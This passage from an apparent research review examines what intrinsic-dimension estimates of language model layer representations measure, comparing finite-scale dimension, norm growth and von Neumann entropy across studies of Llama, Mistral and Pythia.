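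The argument also counts against the strict definition, because a dimension that is zero for every layer of every language model, trained or untrained, cannot distinguish one layer or model from another. Researchers who estimate the ID of text must be interested in some other quantity, even if they have not defined it.

### Dimension at the distances a sample can show

One candidate is the finite-scale dimension, the dimension a cloud of points appears to have at the distances between its sampled points. It can rise while the true dimension stays the same, as an invented example shows.

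If 100 points are scattered evenly over a strip of length 1 and width 0.001, each point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.005 away, five times the width of the strip. Almost all of that distance is along the length, so the cloud looks like a line, and TwoNN would give an estimate of about 1.1. Suppose a linear layer then widens the strip 1,000 times and leaves its length unchanged. The points now fill a square, the nearest neighbour is about 0.05 away in any direction, and the estimate is close to 2. The strip has two dimensions both before and after the layer, which is Lipschitz with $L=1{,}000$, so the theorem holds. The estimate correctly reflects a change in the strip's width relative to the spacing between points, which the theorem does not cover.

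Schulte and Rügamer do not consider this reading, but its main idea predates their paper. Valeriani and colleagues define the ID as the number of coordinates needed to describe the data approximately, which depends on how much error one accepts. Facco and colleagues wanted to count only the soft directions of their simulated molecule, because all the others would appear at a small enough scale. Neither group was responding to the theorem, so using their idea as an answer to it is an inference. Among later papers, Osman and colleagues come closest to this answer, since they treat changes in the estimate with neighbourhood scale as information about the cloud. However, they cite the theorem as a warning about confounds and do not present scale as an answer to it.

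Under the finite-scale reading, a rising profile is meaningful again because it indicates that input differences that were negligible at one layer have become comparable to the dominant ones at the next. Ansuini and colleagues' brightness experiment is a real example. The reading also works for text, because $10^{100}$ separate points can look continuous at the distances between 10,000 sampled ones.

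However, the estimate then depends on the sample as well as the layer. With 100,000 points on the original strip, nearest neighbours would be only about 0.00005 apart, and the estimate would be close to 2 both before and after the layer. A profile therefore has to be read alongside its sample size and neighbourhood scale.

A rise also doesn't mean that the layer has computed anything new. The widening in the example is a linear rescaling, and a linear classifier could do equally well before it by using larger weights. If probes recover more about syntax at the ID peak, something other than rescaling must have made that possible. We also can't tell from the rise whether the amplified differences are grammatical, for example, or noise.

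Two networks that compute the same function can have different profiles if only one widens the strip at some layer and its later weights compensate. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) raises this problem for measures of dimension in general and considers whether each measure stays the same when the hidden coordinates change. Normalisation leaves less room for such changes in transformers, because stretching some directions would affect how the model scales all the others.

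The theorem also allows the true dimension to fall after the peak, but a layer leaves it unchanged if it neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than a fixed factor. Kim and colleagues describe one sufficient condition for layers that add an update to their input. Such a layer is reversible if the update always differs less between two inputs than the inputs themselves do. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, which break representations into simpler features, gives a local version, in which a smooth map preserves the dimension wherever it flattens no direction completely.

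Nobody can guarantee that a trained transformer meets these conditions, as Schulte and Rügamer point out for neural networks in general. If it does, the true dimension is the same at every layer, and both peaks and valleys in the estimates are effects of scale.

Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum test for future estimators, that the estimate should never rise across Lipschitz layers. This is a sensible requirement for an estimator of the strict dimension, but an estimator of the finite-scale dimension that described the strip correctly would fail it.

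### Why the estimate rises in three language models

Schulte and Rügamer also used their last-token clouds from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Pythia-6.9B to look for the cause of the rising estimates. They found that the distances between neighbours grow with depth. In the early layers, the distances to the first and second neighbours grow by about as much as those to the 32nd and 64th, so the ratios between these distances move towards 1 and the estimate rises. In later layers, the more distant neighbours move away slightly faster, and the estimate declines a little.

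The norm of the vectors, meaning their distance from the origin, grows in a similar way. Schulte and Rügamer think this expansion very likely drives the growth in neighbour distances. In their explanation, the model adds each prompt's context to the last token's vector, which moves different prompts into different regions of the space.

The kind of growth matters. The table shows the single-point estimate $1/\ln(r_2/r_1)$ for a point with neighbours at distances 1.0 and 1.1, before and after each of three kinds of expansion.

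| Change | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Both distances tripled | 3.0 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| 2 added to both distances | 3.0 | 3.1 | 30.5 |
| 8 added to both squared distances | 3.000 | 3.035 | 86.7 |

Uniform scaling doesn't change the estimate, so growth in the norm alone cannot explain the rise. The distances must also become more equal.

The last row shows one way this can happen. Suppose a layer adds an update to each prompt's vector, and the difference between any two prompts' updates has the same length and is perpendicular to the difference between their original vectors. By Pythagoras' theorem, all squared distances then grow by the same amount. Distances to the nearest neighbours grow proportionally more than larger distances, so the ratio moves towards 1. Updates that separate prompts in many new directions would have roughly this effect,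 which fits the suggestion that the model is adding context. The finite-scale reading would also predict this effect, because differences along these directions become large enough to affect which points are neighbours.

The results for image models also suggest that growing norms are not the general cause of the rise in estimated ID. In the convolutional networks that Schulte and Rügamer examined, the norms tend to decrease with depth, but the estimated ID still rises in the early layers. They attribute the decrease in norms to the falling number of activations per layer.

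They also examined cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Its average over pairs of prompts changes little between layers, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. They conclude that changes in direction do not drive the estimate.

This conclusion is not safe, because the average covers the wrong pairs. Ten thousand prompts form about 50 million pairs, and at most 10,000 of these consist of a point and its nearest neighbour. For two vectors of length $n$ at an angle $\theta$, the distance is

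$$n\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}.$$

If the cosine similarity between nearest neighbours fell from 0.98 to 0.90, their distance would grow from 0.20 to 0.45 times the vector length, but the average cosine similarity over all pairs would change by less than 0.0001. Changes in direction among near neighbours could therefore account for much of the rise in dimension. Computing the cosine similarity only for the neighbours that GRIDE uses would test this.

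### Spread of variance as an alternative

Schulte and Rügamer found the closest match to the ID curve in the von Neumann entropy. It starts from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix, converts them into shares $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ and combines these as

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

If $m$ directions carry equal variance, $S$ is $\ln m$, so $e^S$ works as an effective number of directions. The entropy and ID curves resemble each other in the three language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

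Schulte and Rügamer therefore propose that an ID profile reflects how widely variance is spread over linear directions rather than the dimension of a manifold. An advantage of this account is that entropy, which measures that spread, can rise without contradicting any theorem.

The two measures can move together because amplifying weak directions raises both, as the strip shows. Before the layer, nearly all of the variance lies along the strip's length, and $e^S$ is almost exactly 1. After the layer, the variance is the same in both directions, and $e^S$ is 2.

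However, two curves that rise and fall together may measure different things. Ansuini and colleagues found that training gave VGG-16 a hump in its ID profile but hardly changed its PCA dimension, which is a cruder measure of linear spread than entropy.

### Entropy that falls where the dimension peaks

The idea of comparing layers by entropy came from *Layer by Layer*, in which Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern. They applied the same formula to the tokens within a single prompt, without subtracting the mean. In Pythia-410M, this "prompt entropy" drops sharply in the middle layers. The drop develops during training and is deeper in larger Pythia models, the largest tested having 1 billion parameters. In BERT, which uses the text on both sides of each word, entropy stays high in all layers.

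Skean and colleagues interpret the drop as compression that removes irrelevant detail. They tested layers on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, and middle layers usually did better than the last one. If spread is treated as a sign of rich content, these results and the last-token curves support opposite conclusions.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the drop to a single token. In many language models, the first token's vector becomes enormous after the first few layers. Let $M$ be its squared norm and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all the other tokens. They proved that the largest direction carries at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared norm. If the first of 1,000 tokens has a vector 1,000 times as long as each of the others, this share is at least 99.9%. By their bound, the entropy is then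 at most 0.015, or 1.015 effective directions, wherever the other 999 vectors point.

They confirmed this in Llama-3-8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. In some other models, the large vector builds up in stages, so they had to block every stage.

Such a token barely affects a neighbour-based estimate, because it supplies only one of about a thousand distance ratios. This is probably why Viswanathan and colleagues could find an early-to-middle ID peak in within-prompt clouds, even though prompt entropy is low over much of the same depth. Both studies include Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, although they use different texts. At least for this kind of cloud, the ID profile cannot simply reflect how variance is spread.

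Entropy profiles can also differ between closely related models. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports that entropy in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B starts high, drops sharply and then rises to a peak near layer 27 of 32. Schulte and Rügamer found that entropy in the original version rises early and then declines. Instruction tuning could explain the difference, but so could the choice of points or whether the mean was subtracted. A study that uses entropy instead of ID therefore still needs to specify the point cloud.

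### The phase claim without a manifold dimension

None of the later papers discussed here disputes the proof. Huang and colleagues accept that the true dimension cannot rise and use the curves to study how the points are arranged and how calibration affects them. Wang and colleagues continue to describe the estimate as the number of local degrees of freedom, and *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* still relies on the abstraction reading.

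If the curve does measure the spread of variance, most of Cheng and colleagues' evidence for an abstraction phase would be unaffected. The results on probes, changing neighbours and the match between models do not depend on what the ID estimate measures. The peak only marks a range of layers, and a peak in spread would mark it equally well.

But the peak would no longer be evidence that representing syntax and meaning takes more coordinates than representing words. Any kind of context could widen the spread, so only the probes and other tests of content could support the inference from the peak to abstraction.

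The word "phase" would also need a more careful definition. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three phases based on prompt entropy: mixing in roughly the first 20% of the layers, compression up to about 85%, and refinement after that. Their compression phase includes most of the depth at which Cheng and colleagues found a high-dimensional phase in four of their five models. The two descriptions are compatible because one concerns the tokens of a single prompt and the other concerns the last tokens of many prompts. But "compressed" and "high-dimensional" each describe a layer only in relation to a particular cloud of points.

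A simulation could test whether the spread of variance is enough to explain the ID profile. For each layer, one would draw 10,000 random vectors from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real vectors and apply GRIDE to both sets. Both sets would have the same spread of variance, and therefore the same entropy, apart from sampling error. If the ID of the Gaussian vectors rose and fell across the layers in the same way, the spread of variance would be a sufficient explanation. If their profile had a different shape, the peak would have to depend on something the covariance leaves out, such as clusters or curvature.
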